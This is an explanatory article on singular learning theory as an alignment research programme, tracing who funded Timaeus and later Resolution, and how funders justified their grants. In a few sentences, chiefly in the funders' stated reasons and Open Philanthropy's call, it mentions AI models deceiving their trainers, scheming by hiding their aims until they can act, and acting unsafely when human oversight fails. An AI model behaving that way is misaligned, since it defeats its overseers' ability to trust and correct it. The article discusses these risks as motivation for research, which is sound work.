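# Funding singular learning theory as alignment research: who paid for Timaeus, and whether the theory's predictions about neural network training hold

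## Singular learning theory, Timaeus and its funders

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000. It describes learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Since 2023 a small nonprofit, Timaeus, has applied the theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want them to do. Individual donors and small funds paid for the work at first. Later most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2026 Timaeus became part of Resolution, a bigger organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million.

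### Training a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Given the first half of a sentence, for example, it multiplies and adds numbers to compute a probability for each possible next word. The loss measures how bad a network's outputs are on the training data. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next.

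Training usually starts from random parameters. A program takes a small batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, each time with a new batch. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because the batches are chosen at random. Engineers save copies of the parameters along the way, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000.

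The loss landscape is like a map on which each point is a parameter setting and the height of the ground is the loss there. Training moves mostly downhill across it. The real landscape has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and a low region need not have a single lowest point.

### Where classical statistics stops working

Much of textbook statistics assumes such a pit. When a scientist fits a straight line to ordinary data, one slope and one intercept fit best, and moving away from them in any direction makes the fit worse. Near the best point, the loss is shaped like a bowl. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and if even a tiny change in the parameters changes the predictions. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who brought SLT to alignment, told Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that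 many results depend on those two conditions. One such result is asymptotic normality, which means that as data accumulate, the remaining uncertainty about the parameters shrinks into a bell curve around the best value.

Neural networks break both conditions. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the weights going into the neuron are doubled and the weights coming out are halved, the network still computes the same function. The same is true for any positive factor, so the best parameters form at least a curve, and the bowl becomes a valley with a flat floor. A model that is not regular is singular, and according to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular.

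The doubling trick works in any ReLU network, whatever it has learned. Other flat directions depend on the particular solution, and they make singularity more than a technical nuisance. Murfet illustrated this with a ten-parameter model. Near one solution, all ten parameters affect the loss. Near another, only eight do, and the other two can vary without changing it. The second solution is simpler in the sense that it fixes the values of fewer parameters. SLT makes this idea exact with a quantity called the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions and need not be a whole number.

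The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, penalizes a model for every parameter it has. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) notes that by this standard one should almost never choose a deep network. Yet deep networks predict well. The criterion gives the wrong answer because its derivation assumes the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. The correct penalty for a singular model uses the learning coefficient, which may be far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

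SLT describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner holds a probability for every possible parameter setting and revises the whole distribution (the posterior) as data arrive. Nobody trains large networks this way. They are trained with SGD, which adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss, and no general theorem extends SLT's results to SGD.

### From statistics to alignment

Watanabe's early paper *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* addressed a statistical problem: how well layered networks and mixtures of bell curves generalise, given that the usual theorems fail for them. It used resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 and that lets a mathematician replace a badly behaved shape with a well-behaved one that keeps the properties of interest. Two textbooks followed, in 2009 and 2018. None of this work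 concerned alignment. Only in a later review, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, did Watanabe (2024) present a foundation for alignment as the theory's "most recent advance". Research on the theory also continues outside alignment. MPI CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days* was announced as a two-day meeting in Dresden in October 2026 for researchers from singularity theory, statistics and machine learning. One of its stated goals was to clarify what the theory can contribute to present-day practice.

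Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought it was "some kind of crazy theory" and put it away. He returned to it because of the Go program AlphaGo and early evidence that neural networks improve predictably with scale. In 2020 he and Wei wrote a paper inviting deep learning researchers to take up the theory. It was about generalisation, not safety.

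Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, wrote to ask whether SLT was relevant to alignment. Murfet did not answer the first email, and he told Filan that when he did reply, he said no. The alignment writing that made sense to him as a mathematician was by people such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, whose work on the theory of idealised agents seemed far from the statistics of neural networks. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and taking the pace of AI progress more seriously, and set out his ideas in an "SLT for Alignment Plan" for metauni, an online learning community he had founded.

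Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics and was then in a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers, did much to popularise the theory. His post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* introduced it to readers of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, and he and Gietelink Oldenziel argued for it there in a series of posts. Hoogland called SLT "a non-negotiable prerequisite for any theory of deep learning", but his introductory post also listed objections. His "overall biggest source of doubt" was the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD.

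In June 2023 the group held the SLT and Alignment Summit, with a week of online lectures followed by a week in Berkeley. Shaowei Lin, a mathematician whose doctorate was on SLT, wrote in the announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023), that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that real progress would probably require a breakthrough there. The organisers reported about 140 participants online and 40 in person in the funding proposal they posted on Manifund soon afterwards.

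That proposal was for developmental interpretability, a research agenda that came out of the summit. Interpretability research tries to work out which algorithms a network runs internally, and much of it studies networks after training. Murfet's idea was to watch the structure form during training, as an embryologist watches an animal develop. The agenda's founding bet was that important structures appear in phase transitions, relatively sharp reorganisations that could be detected and studied one at a time. SLT gave a reason to expect them, because in the Bayesian setting the posterior can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

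The launch post *Announcing Timaeus* identified the strongest critique of the programme as the possibility that phase transitions were too rare, or a poor target for alignment. When a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had established them in networks beyond toy size, the research group replied that nobody had yet done so for Bayesian phase transitions. By late 2024 the programme had widened. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told Filan that developmental interpretability was one part of a larger effort, which would also examine single snapshots of a network and study how the local landscape changes with the data.

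### Why it might matter for safety

Developers currently align a language model largely by choosing what it learns from, and do not write its behaviour into the network directly. They fine-tune it on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want, or they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train the model towards the preferred kind, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 2025 post *SLT for AI Safety* sums this up with the slogan "Alignment is data engineering."

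*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), states the case most fully. Four of its eight authors had Timaeus affiliations. It starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently. They may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and a test made of familiar inputs will not distinguish them. To predict what a model will do in new circumstances, one would want to know which internal algorithm the data produced.

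SLT adds a specific worry because, with limited data, a Bayesian learner can prefer a simple solution with slightly higher loss to a complex one with lower loss. If the complex solution is the conduct the developers intended, with all its exceptions, and the simple one is a shortcut that agrees with it almost everywhere, training might settle on the shortcut even though unlimited data would single out the intended conduct. Murfet had raised a related concern with Filan. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain an enormous range of observations, and a network may encode them deeply. The good behaviour that developers add late in training may be a shallower pattern and so the first to give way when conditions change.

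It is hard to dispute that training data shapes behaviour, and one can believe this without believing in SLT. The worry about shortcuts also depends on SGD resembling Bayesian learning closely enough for the same preference to appear. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, with a small experiment in its favour. They also answer people who think trial and error will be enough. Engineers built steam engines by tinkering too, they write, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety came to require thermodynamics. This is a fair reason to want some theory of deep learning, but it does not show that SLT is the right one. They also concede that it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is intractable.

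### Timaeus and the people who paid for it

Timaeus launched in October 2023. In its core team, Hoogland was executive director, Stan van Wingerden handled operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Van Wingerden had trained as a physicist and led technology at an algorithmic trading firm. Sources differ on Murfet's role. The launch post credits him with the research agenda but leaves him out of the core team, the Manifund proposal from a few months earlier includes him in it, and *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him and Hoogland as the founders. At first, Murfet and his students in Melbourne concentrated on theory and Timaeus on experiments. He later gave up his tenured post and became Timaeus's head of research.

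In June 2026 Timaeus joined with researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to form a new nonprofit, first named Sequent and now called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. SLT is one of its several lines of work. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the launch post, says the theory "cannot itself provide the full picture" because it might show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for.

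The first funder was Manifund, a website where applicants post their proposals in public. Manifund also gives budgets to selected people, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was among the leading backers of the first Timaeus grant. He had been Hoogland's mentor and was an adviser to the new organisation. Such overlaps are common in a field this small, but they mean that some of the earliest money came from a person already close to the work.

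Three other funders were small by later standards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money, mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on the advice of a panel of recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes mostly modest grants to individuals and young organisations; it has also supported Filan's podcast. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is also a pooled fund, and UK AISI lists it among the backers of its grant programme, the Alignment Project.

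Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a much larger funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the Resolution grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Resolution wrote in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would initially have no other funder.

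### The claim at issue

SLT's supporters thought it stood out from earlier mathematical work on alignment because its predictions could be checked against training runs. *My hopes for alignment*, a LessWrong post from the month Timaeus launched, admires Kosoy's work on agents but is uneasy about the "giant stack of assumptions" under it. The post's enthusiasm for SLT came from a plot of a training run in which the loss fell while the estimated learning coefficient rose, as the theory predicts for a phase transition. It calls this "the most beautiful verification of a theoretical prediction in my lifetime", though one plot is thin evidence. Hoogland was more careful in conversation with Filan, saying that SLT makes "pretty concrete predictions" about how a model can change as it learns, at least in the Bayesian setting, and that much of the work is finding out how far they carry over to SGD.

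The claim under examination is that researchers can test SLT's predictions against real training runs, whereas they had no comparable way to test the earlier theory of idealised agents.

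## Who paid, when and how much

Timaeus started in 2023 with about $145,000. Before the 2026 merger it raised at least another $2.7 million, most of it from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Resolution then received a commitment of up to $160 million for a much wider programme that includes SLT. The table lists the grants in order.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Manifund regrantors and donors | $144,650 | Six-month test of developmental interpretability |
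| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $426,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $29,400 | General support |
| By mid-2024 | LTFF and AISTOF | About $200,000 together (by subtraction) | Not stated |
| From mid-2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 of $670,000 requested | Applying SLT to near-term safety problems |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $343,000 | General support |
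| Date not stated | UK AISI | Not stated | Research, including work on model compression |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 in two grants | Operating expenses |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching funds | General support |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million on conditions | Alignment theory and experiments, including SLT |

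### From the first regrant to the merger

The founders had no other funding when they posted their first proposal on Manifund, but they had also sent broader applications to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, whose largest funder was Tallinn. The project page lists $144,650 raised, and Timaeus (2025) rounds its initial budget to $145,000. Manifund (2026) counts $143,000 from its regrantors, which it dates to August 2023. Small donors may explain the difference between Manifund's figure and the project page's.

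Manifund also credits SFF with a grant of $455,000 that autumn. That figure combines $426,000 from SFF's own process and $29,400 from Lightspeed, both listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Tallinn paid both amounts.

Each recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimates how much good an additional dollar would do at each organisation, and an algorithm uses these estimates to let the recommenders take turns allocating money. This favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that all $343,000 for Timaeus came from the six recommenders on the main track. A simulated recommender, built by averaging the whole panel's estimates, allocated it nothing, but had only $1.7 million to distribute among all applicants, so the zero is not a rejection.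 Still, an SFF grant is better evidence that someone on the panel was keen than that the panel as a whole was.

By the middle of 2024 Timaeus had secured $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, LTFF and AISTOF, according to its second Manifund appeal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. If that total includes the first regrants, as it seems to, $600,000 came from Manifund and Tallinn and about $200,000 from LTFF and AISTOF. It is unclear how much each of those two funds gave. LTFF's public reports are deliberately incomplete, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that 25 grantees, who received a total of $790,251 from May 2023 to March 2024, had asked for anonymity.

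The second appeal asked for $670,000 to cover eight months, including $355,000 for researchers and $55,000 for computing. Donors gave $80,680, or 12% of the request. One of them, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office. Manifund accepts such conflicts if donors declare them. In his closing update of August 2026, Hoogland wrote that grants from UK AISI, Coefficient Giving and SFF had made up the rest of the runway. The shortfall was one reason Timaeus did not attempt all four projects it had proposed.

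The figures for 2025 conflict. *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), an entry in the grants database of Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, records two grants totalling $1,557,000, awarded in January. Open Philanthropy published the same total on its grants list. But Manifund's 2026 post reports two Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The $2 million grant cannot be one of the two January grants, which together come to less than that. Manifund may have rounded the January total down to $1.5 million and added a later grant of $2 million; otherwise its figures are wrong.

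Timaeus's own accounts fit the smaller figure, at least for the start of the year. Early in 2025 it reported around $2.5 million in funding for that year. The January grants and SFF's 2024 grant total $1.9 million, which leaves about $600,000 for UK AISI's contribution, savings and anything else. A further $2 million would not have fitted into that budget, though it could have arrived later. The funder's own figure is safer, so the calculations below use it unless otherwise stated. Using Manifund's figure and the full SFF match would increase Timaeus's total funding before the merger from about $2.85 million to about $5 million. Neither total includes UK AISI's money.

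Hoogland didn't say how much UK AISI gave, but he credited it with funding a paper on compressing neural networks. By early 2025, Timaeus and UK AISI were working together on two projects. One was about whether SLT could be used to distinguish memorised test answers from real ability. The other was about how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal it. The two groups later said their experience of working together was one of the driving reasons for founding Resolution.

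According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn gave Timaeus $70,000 early, through what SFF calls a speculation grant, and pledged up to another $206,000 to match outside donations at 75 cents per dollar. To receive the full match, Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 elsewhere by 30 September 2026. SFF published the pledge but not the amount eventually paid.

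### How much came from one donor

The largest funder supplied more than half of the traceable money in every year. The middle column below includes only grants with a known amount and year. The last column includes money when it is uncertain whether or when it was paid.

| Year | Largest funder | Share of dated grants | Share if the uncertain money counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | 76% | 57%, if all the LTFF and AISTOF money came in 2023 |
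| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | 81% | 55%, if all of it came in 2024 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 96% | 85%, if SFF paid its full match |
| 2026 (Resolution) | Coefficient Giving | 100% | 100% |

UK AISI's grants would lower Coefficient Giving's share for 2024, 2025 or both. Another estimate for 2025 compares the January grants with the $2.5 million Timaeus reported. The grants made up 62% of that amount if Timaeus meant to spend them all that year. But if Manifund is right about the extra money, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 grants was between 93% and 98%.

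Most of Timaeus's early money came from Tallinn, who gave about $800,000 of the $1.2 million it raised in 2023 and 2024. He also helped fund some of its other supporters, so the four listed supporters were not four separate sources of money. In the same 2023 round that supported Timaeus, he gave LTFF more than $760,000 through SFF and Lightspeed, and SFF's 2024 round included $90,000 for Manifund. These grants don't show that he influenced the other funders' decisions about Timaeus.

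Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The January 2025 grants to Timaeus equal 13% of that sum. The grants were substantial support for a team of eight working on an unusual theory, and they came well before Resolution.

### The merger and the $160 million

The founders announced the new organisation, Resolution, in June 2026 with an initial fundraising target of $100 million to $150 million. It planned to grow to between 40 and 80 full-time staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI systems that would do part of the research. Money was one of the stated reasons for merging. The founders wrote that a larger organisation offers "a larger single target for funding" and can spread the cost of security across many projects. They expected to need good security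 before AI companies would give them access to the companies' most advanced models.

Coefficient Giving's commitment of up to $160 million exceeded the top of that range. Pirate Wires (2026) reported on 10 July that Resolution had announced it that week. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Resolution wrote that it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. It hoped to find other funders after showing some success with partly automated research.

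The base includes a small budget for Resolution to regrant to outside alignment researchers and to shared services it relies on. Resolution itself began partly with a Manifund regrant.

Only part of the $160 million will go to singular learning theory (SLT), and the amount is not public. Resolution may also study scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge), game theory, and the personas that language models adopt. SLT shares the learning theory area with other approaches. Directors have considerable freedom within their areas and report to Irving. Coefficient Giving's description of the grant mentions Irving and "rigorous alignment research", but not Timaeus or SLT.

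The grant's size also reflects how much Coefficient Giving was spending by then. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The Resolution commitment nearly equals the 2024 total but is at most 16% of the total expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving had simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved a $10 million grant for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. By comparison, six weeks for Resolution does not look unusually fast, especially since Coefficient Giving had already been funding Timaeus for over a year.

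### Researchers outside Timaeus

Safety funders paid for only part of the SLT research that Timaeus relied on. Several of the main early papers had authors at the University of Melbourne, including Murfet, Susan Wei and the younger researchers Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen. The university was therefore paying Murfet while Timaeus was raising its first few hundred thousand dollars, and the grant totals don't include his pay. After he gave up tenure, his work depended on philanthropy.

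Wei has stayed in academia and is, according to her website, an associate professor in the statistics department at Monash University. She previously held a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, an Australian government fellowship, and was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney. Her interests include Bayesian deep learning more generally, so not all of that support can be counted as funding for SLT.

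A few individual grants also appear in public lists. Lightspeed recommended $50,900 in 2023 for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", almost certainly for Liam Carroll, who worked on one of the first developmental interpretability papers as an independent researcher and later joined Timaeus. LTFF gave Garrett Baker a three-month stipend to use SLT to explain and control how values develop in machine learning systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS 3-month stipend to use singular learning theory to explain & control*. SFF's 2023 list includes $20,000 for the organisers of the SLT summit, less than a twentieth of what Tallinn gave Timaeus in the same round. The Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, agreed to share the cost of its joint projects with Timaeus.

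The UK government may have become a larger source of funding. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, the project's call for learning theory proposals, refers to SLT several times. One question is whether learning coefficients, measured during training, can predict when a model's abilities or honesty will change. Another is whether susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data, can show what new training data would produce a desired change in behaviour.

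The first round of UK AISI's alignment funding programme drew more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million in total and listed learning theory among the winning projects' fields. Individual awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The announcement did not break the total down by field, and none of the three projects it described in detail uses SLT. One of them, at Stanford, also tries to make the results of training more predictable, but with a different kind of optimiser. The programme clearly invited SLT research, but how much of the £27 million, if any, paid for it is unknown.

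AISI did not expect to run a similar round in 2026, and by the middle of that year some members of the Alignment Team, which had run the programme, were leaving for Resolution. SLT researchers seeking money outside Resolution had lost one of the few funders that had asked for such work by name, although AISI planned other academic grants.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund used the Resolution grant to argue that its first regrant to Timaeus had been an extraordinary success. It compared donors to investors buying shares in a start-up. If each year's donors bought the same fraction of Timaeus, its value would rise in proportion to the money raised.

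To apply this, Manifund chose to credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. Dividing that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a multiple of 53. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 was worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had ever spent on regranting.

Manifund acknowledges that the 20% is a guess. Four of the seven people on Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, which might justify 50% or more. But Irving leads the organisation, and his reputation may have mattered far more to Coefficient Giving than anyone else's, in which case 5% might be reasonable.

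| Share credited to Timaeus | Part of the $160 million | Multiple of 2023 money | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 million | 13 | $1.9 million |
| 20% | $32 million | 53 | $7.6 million |
| 50% | $80 million | 133 | $19.1 million |

The result can vary tenfold depending on a number that nobody can measure. It also depends on whether the conditional part of the grant is counted. If only the $108 million base counts, a 20% share gives a multiple of 36, and Manifund's stake is worth about $5.15 million. That is slightly less than Manifund's regranting budget, so the claim that this one grant would repay all the others no longer holds.

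The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. If each year's donors had bought 20% of Timaeus, then after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds the first donors would have 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of their original fraction. Their return would be about 27-fold instead of 53-fold, which is still very high.

Even a perfect version of the calculation would not measure the value of the research. Investors price a company by the profits they expect, whereas a grant is a budget for future work. Resolution's grant is large because it plans to hire dozens of people, pay them well above the usual nonprofit salaries, and buy a lot of computing power. An organisation with equally good ideas and cheaper methods would have asked for less, and its early donors would have done worse by Manifund's measure. Coefficient Giving's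 growing budget also raises the multiple, although it has no bearing on whether SLT is correct.

Moreover, the "market price" in this case came from a single buyer, Coefficient Giving. Donors who tried to maximise this kind of return would learn to predict what Coefficient Giving will want in three years. That skill would be useful if Coefficient Giving judges research well, but donors cannot tell from the multiple whether it does, because the multiple reflects only Coefficient Giving's own decision.

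Manifund also chose its example after seeing the result. EA Funds, which runs LTFF, expects most early grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest. If so, nearly any funder with enough grants can find one with a very high multiple. To judge Manifund's regrantors fairly, one would need the returns on all their 2023 grants, including those that failed.

The best argument for the first regrant is that, as Hoogland said, it let Timaeus "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". This seems a reasonable account of what the regrantors' money did, since Tallinn's $455,400 followed later in the same year. Timaeus might well have existed without them, but it would have started later and perhaps with less to show SFF. A few months' head start could be an excellent use of $143,000 if the research is good, which has to be judged on other evidence.

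Manifund's larger complaint is about what it calls "funder chicken". Suppose two funders both want a $200,000 project to happen. If one pays, the other gets the project anyway and can spend its own $200,000 on something else, so each has a reason to wait. Meanwhile the applicant, whom either funder would have supported alone, has no money. Venture capital investors, by contrast, have a reason to act quickly, because if they wait they may lose the deal or have to pay more for it.

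One commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading that some SFF grantmakers are less willing to support a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to do so. The commenter suggested that large funders repay small ones. If a small fund gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of the second grant would go back to the small fund. Small funders would then have a reason to find and fund projects early if Coefficient Giving was likely to support them. SFF's speculation grants work in a somewhat similar way, and Timaeus received these early grants in both 2024 and 2025.

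The 2024 appeal may have failed because of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for others to pay. Donors provided 12% of the request, and within about a year three larger funders had supplied the rest of the runway. But the small donors may also have found the proposal unconvincing or had little money left. SFF's 2025 matching pledge was an attempt to encourage other donors to give, since it rewarded Timaeus for each outside dollar. It also recreated the waiting problem slightly, because three-quarters of the award would arrive only after someone else had paid.

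## What funders said they were paying for, and the comparison with agent theory

The donors who gave Timaeus its first small grants explained their reasons at greater length than Open Philanthropy, which later gave it more than ten times as much. Those reasons had more to do with the people and the novelty of the research than with whether anyone could test the theory. Open Philanthropy did write about testing theories on real networks, but in a general call for proposals that it published after making the award.

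### The small donors' reasons

Evan Hubinger was the main funder of the first Manifund grant, according to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, and three other regrantors joined him. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, attributed the grant to Hubinger's private knowledge of Hoogland, whom he had mentored in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Hubinger could therefore judge Hoogland's ability better than a stranger who read the proposal. Richardson, who works at Manifund, was "not well placed" to say how likely the research was to succeed. Hubinger also advised Timaeus, and his close ties made him less independent as well as better informed.

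Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave $20,000 from a budget of $50,000 and wrote the fullest explanation. Hoogland had told him that one paper cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, so he paid for half a paper and invited others to fund the rest. He thought the approach was underexplored and might eventually help to predict and steer dangerous behaviour, such as a model deceiving the people who train it. It also offered work to physicists and mathematicians who wanted to enter the field but had no obvious way in. Timing mattered too, because Hoogland and Murfet needed more money within a week to hire another assistant, and Open Philanthropy and SFF seemed reluctant, or at least slower.

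Kidd had read several of their posts and watched several talks, but still felt that he did not "entirely grasp the research direction". He hoped the money would produce early exploratory work that showed how useful SLT was to AI safety. Of the early reasons for funding, this is the closest to an argument from testing, but whether the research is useful is a less precise question than whether a training run matches a prediction. Kidd noted that Hoogland had been through his programme and judged that this was not a conflict of interest.

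Rachel Weinberg, another of the four, considered offering a dominance assurance contract to draw in more regrantors, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023). Such a contract pays a bonus to people who pledged if the total falls short of its target, so nobody loses by pledging early.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI gave to the second appeal, in 2024. In a comment on the Timaeus project page, he praised the team's execution and gave Timaeus some credit for interesting other researchers, including a group at the nonprofit EleutherAI, in how networks change during training. But he acknowledged that he knew little about the theory, had not evaluated the research in depth, and asked people not to defer to him. He was sceptical of this category of theory because he had seen elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, explain less than people hoped.

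The neural tangent kernel comes from a 2018 result about networks with infinitely wide layers. The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move to produce a given change in the output. In the limit the weights hardly move at all, and the output responds to them almost linearly. Training then becomes a kind of regression that mathematicians can solve exactly. In ordinary networks, however, the weights move far enough to build new internal representations of the data. The limit rules this out, yet it seems to be much of the reason deep learning works. The mathematics was correct, but it does not describe most training in practice.

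SLT also makes idealised assumptions. It assumes exact Bayesian learning, and its main results hold as the amount of data goes to infinity. If those assumptions matter as much as infinite width did, SLT could also be correct but disappointing. Gleave said he would need more evidence than usual to be convinced, but he donated anyway. He expected that if the work was a dead end, Timaeus would eventually recognise this and move on to something else valuable.

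Gleave disclosed small ties to Timaeus. He met the team about once a month but had no seat on the board, and FAR.AI's shared office might earn a little more revenue if Timaeus hired people nearby. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant, partly because Timaeus had been among the projects that regrantors were most excited about the year before. He added that Manifund would very likely support a regrant from Gleave to FAR.AI itself if Gleave thought the project important. Readers who know about these ties can give Gleave's recommendation less weight, but they need another source for an independent one.

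Few of the opinions were independent, because donors took notice of each other. Manifund (2025) thought that the public comments by Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus to raise more from SFF. Hoogland told Richardson that public backing let other funders see who supported the work and why, which built credibility while the idea was still new. If so, some of SFF's confidence rested on the judgement of a former mentor and of a regrantor who said he did not fully understand the research. Relying on such judgements was a sensible way to place $20,000 quickly, but the later grants are weaker evidence for SLT than they would be if each funder had examined the theory separately.

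### Open Philanthropy's explanation

Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025), the database entry for Open Philanthropy's two grants, explains them in three sentences, only one of which gives a reason: Timaeus wants to use SLT to understand how training data and network architecture determine the way models generalise, "which could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The entry does not discuss the evidence for SLT, the objections to it or other uses for the money. Open Philanthropy may well have written a longer case internally, as large funders often do, but it did not publish one.

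UK AISI, another of Timaeus's funders, argues in its call for learning theory proposals that failures of learning can cause alignment to break down. A model may do well on its training loss and then act unsafely when the inputs change or human oversight fails. If researchers could measure what shapes the learning process, developers might be able to control it. UK AISI gave this as a reason for a new research programme, but did not present it as the reason for its grants to Timaeus.

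Open Philanthropy's most useful statement about theory is *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). In it, the foundation said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research in 21 areas, with applications open until 15 April. The profile page of jake_mendel, one of the three staff members who posted the call on LessWrong, dates the first post to 6 February. The January grants to Timaeus therefore did not come out of this call, and the text cannot show why Open Philanthropy made them, but it does show how the foundation's technical staff thought about theory within weeks of the decision.

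In its call, Open Philanthropy pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories of how they work, not through direct trial and error. It hoped for similar theories for AI systems, particularly those far more capable than people, on which many current safety techniques seem likely to fail. It also acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful.

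Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), includes an area called "Theoretical study of inductive biases". An inductive bias is a tendency of the training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The foundation wanted to know why networks generalise well, when they fail to, what internal structures a model is likely to learn, and how likely training is to produce scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. On internal structures, it cited work by Hoogland and colleagues as an example of following a network's development over training.

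One project Open Philanthropy suggested was to investigate how deep learning departs from the idealised limits studied in SLT, the neural tangent kernel and an approach based on stochastic differential equations. Gleave had made the same comparison between SLT and the neural tangent kernel a few months earlier. Open Philanthropy evidently did not consider it settled that SLT matches real training, since it was offering to pay people to find out where the two differ.

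To be eligible, researchers also had to "verify that theoretical claims aren't commonly violated in practice by real neural networks". Open Philanthropy preferred them to start with toy models and move to real language models as early as possible. Where an experiment could answer a question about present models, it thought running the experiment was usually more sensible than "doing math or theorizing". It wanted theory for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave when there are too many inputs to test.

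Open Philanthropy showed moderate enthusiasm for the study of inductive biases. It starred the eight areas it most wanted to fund, marked three with a dagger to warn of a high bar, and left ten unmarked, including this one. The theoretical topic it starred was estimating the probability of misbehaviour so rare that random sampling would never find it.

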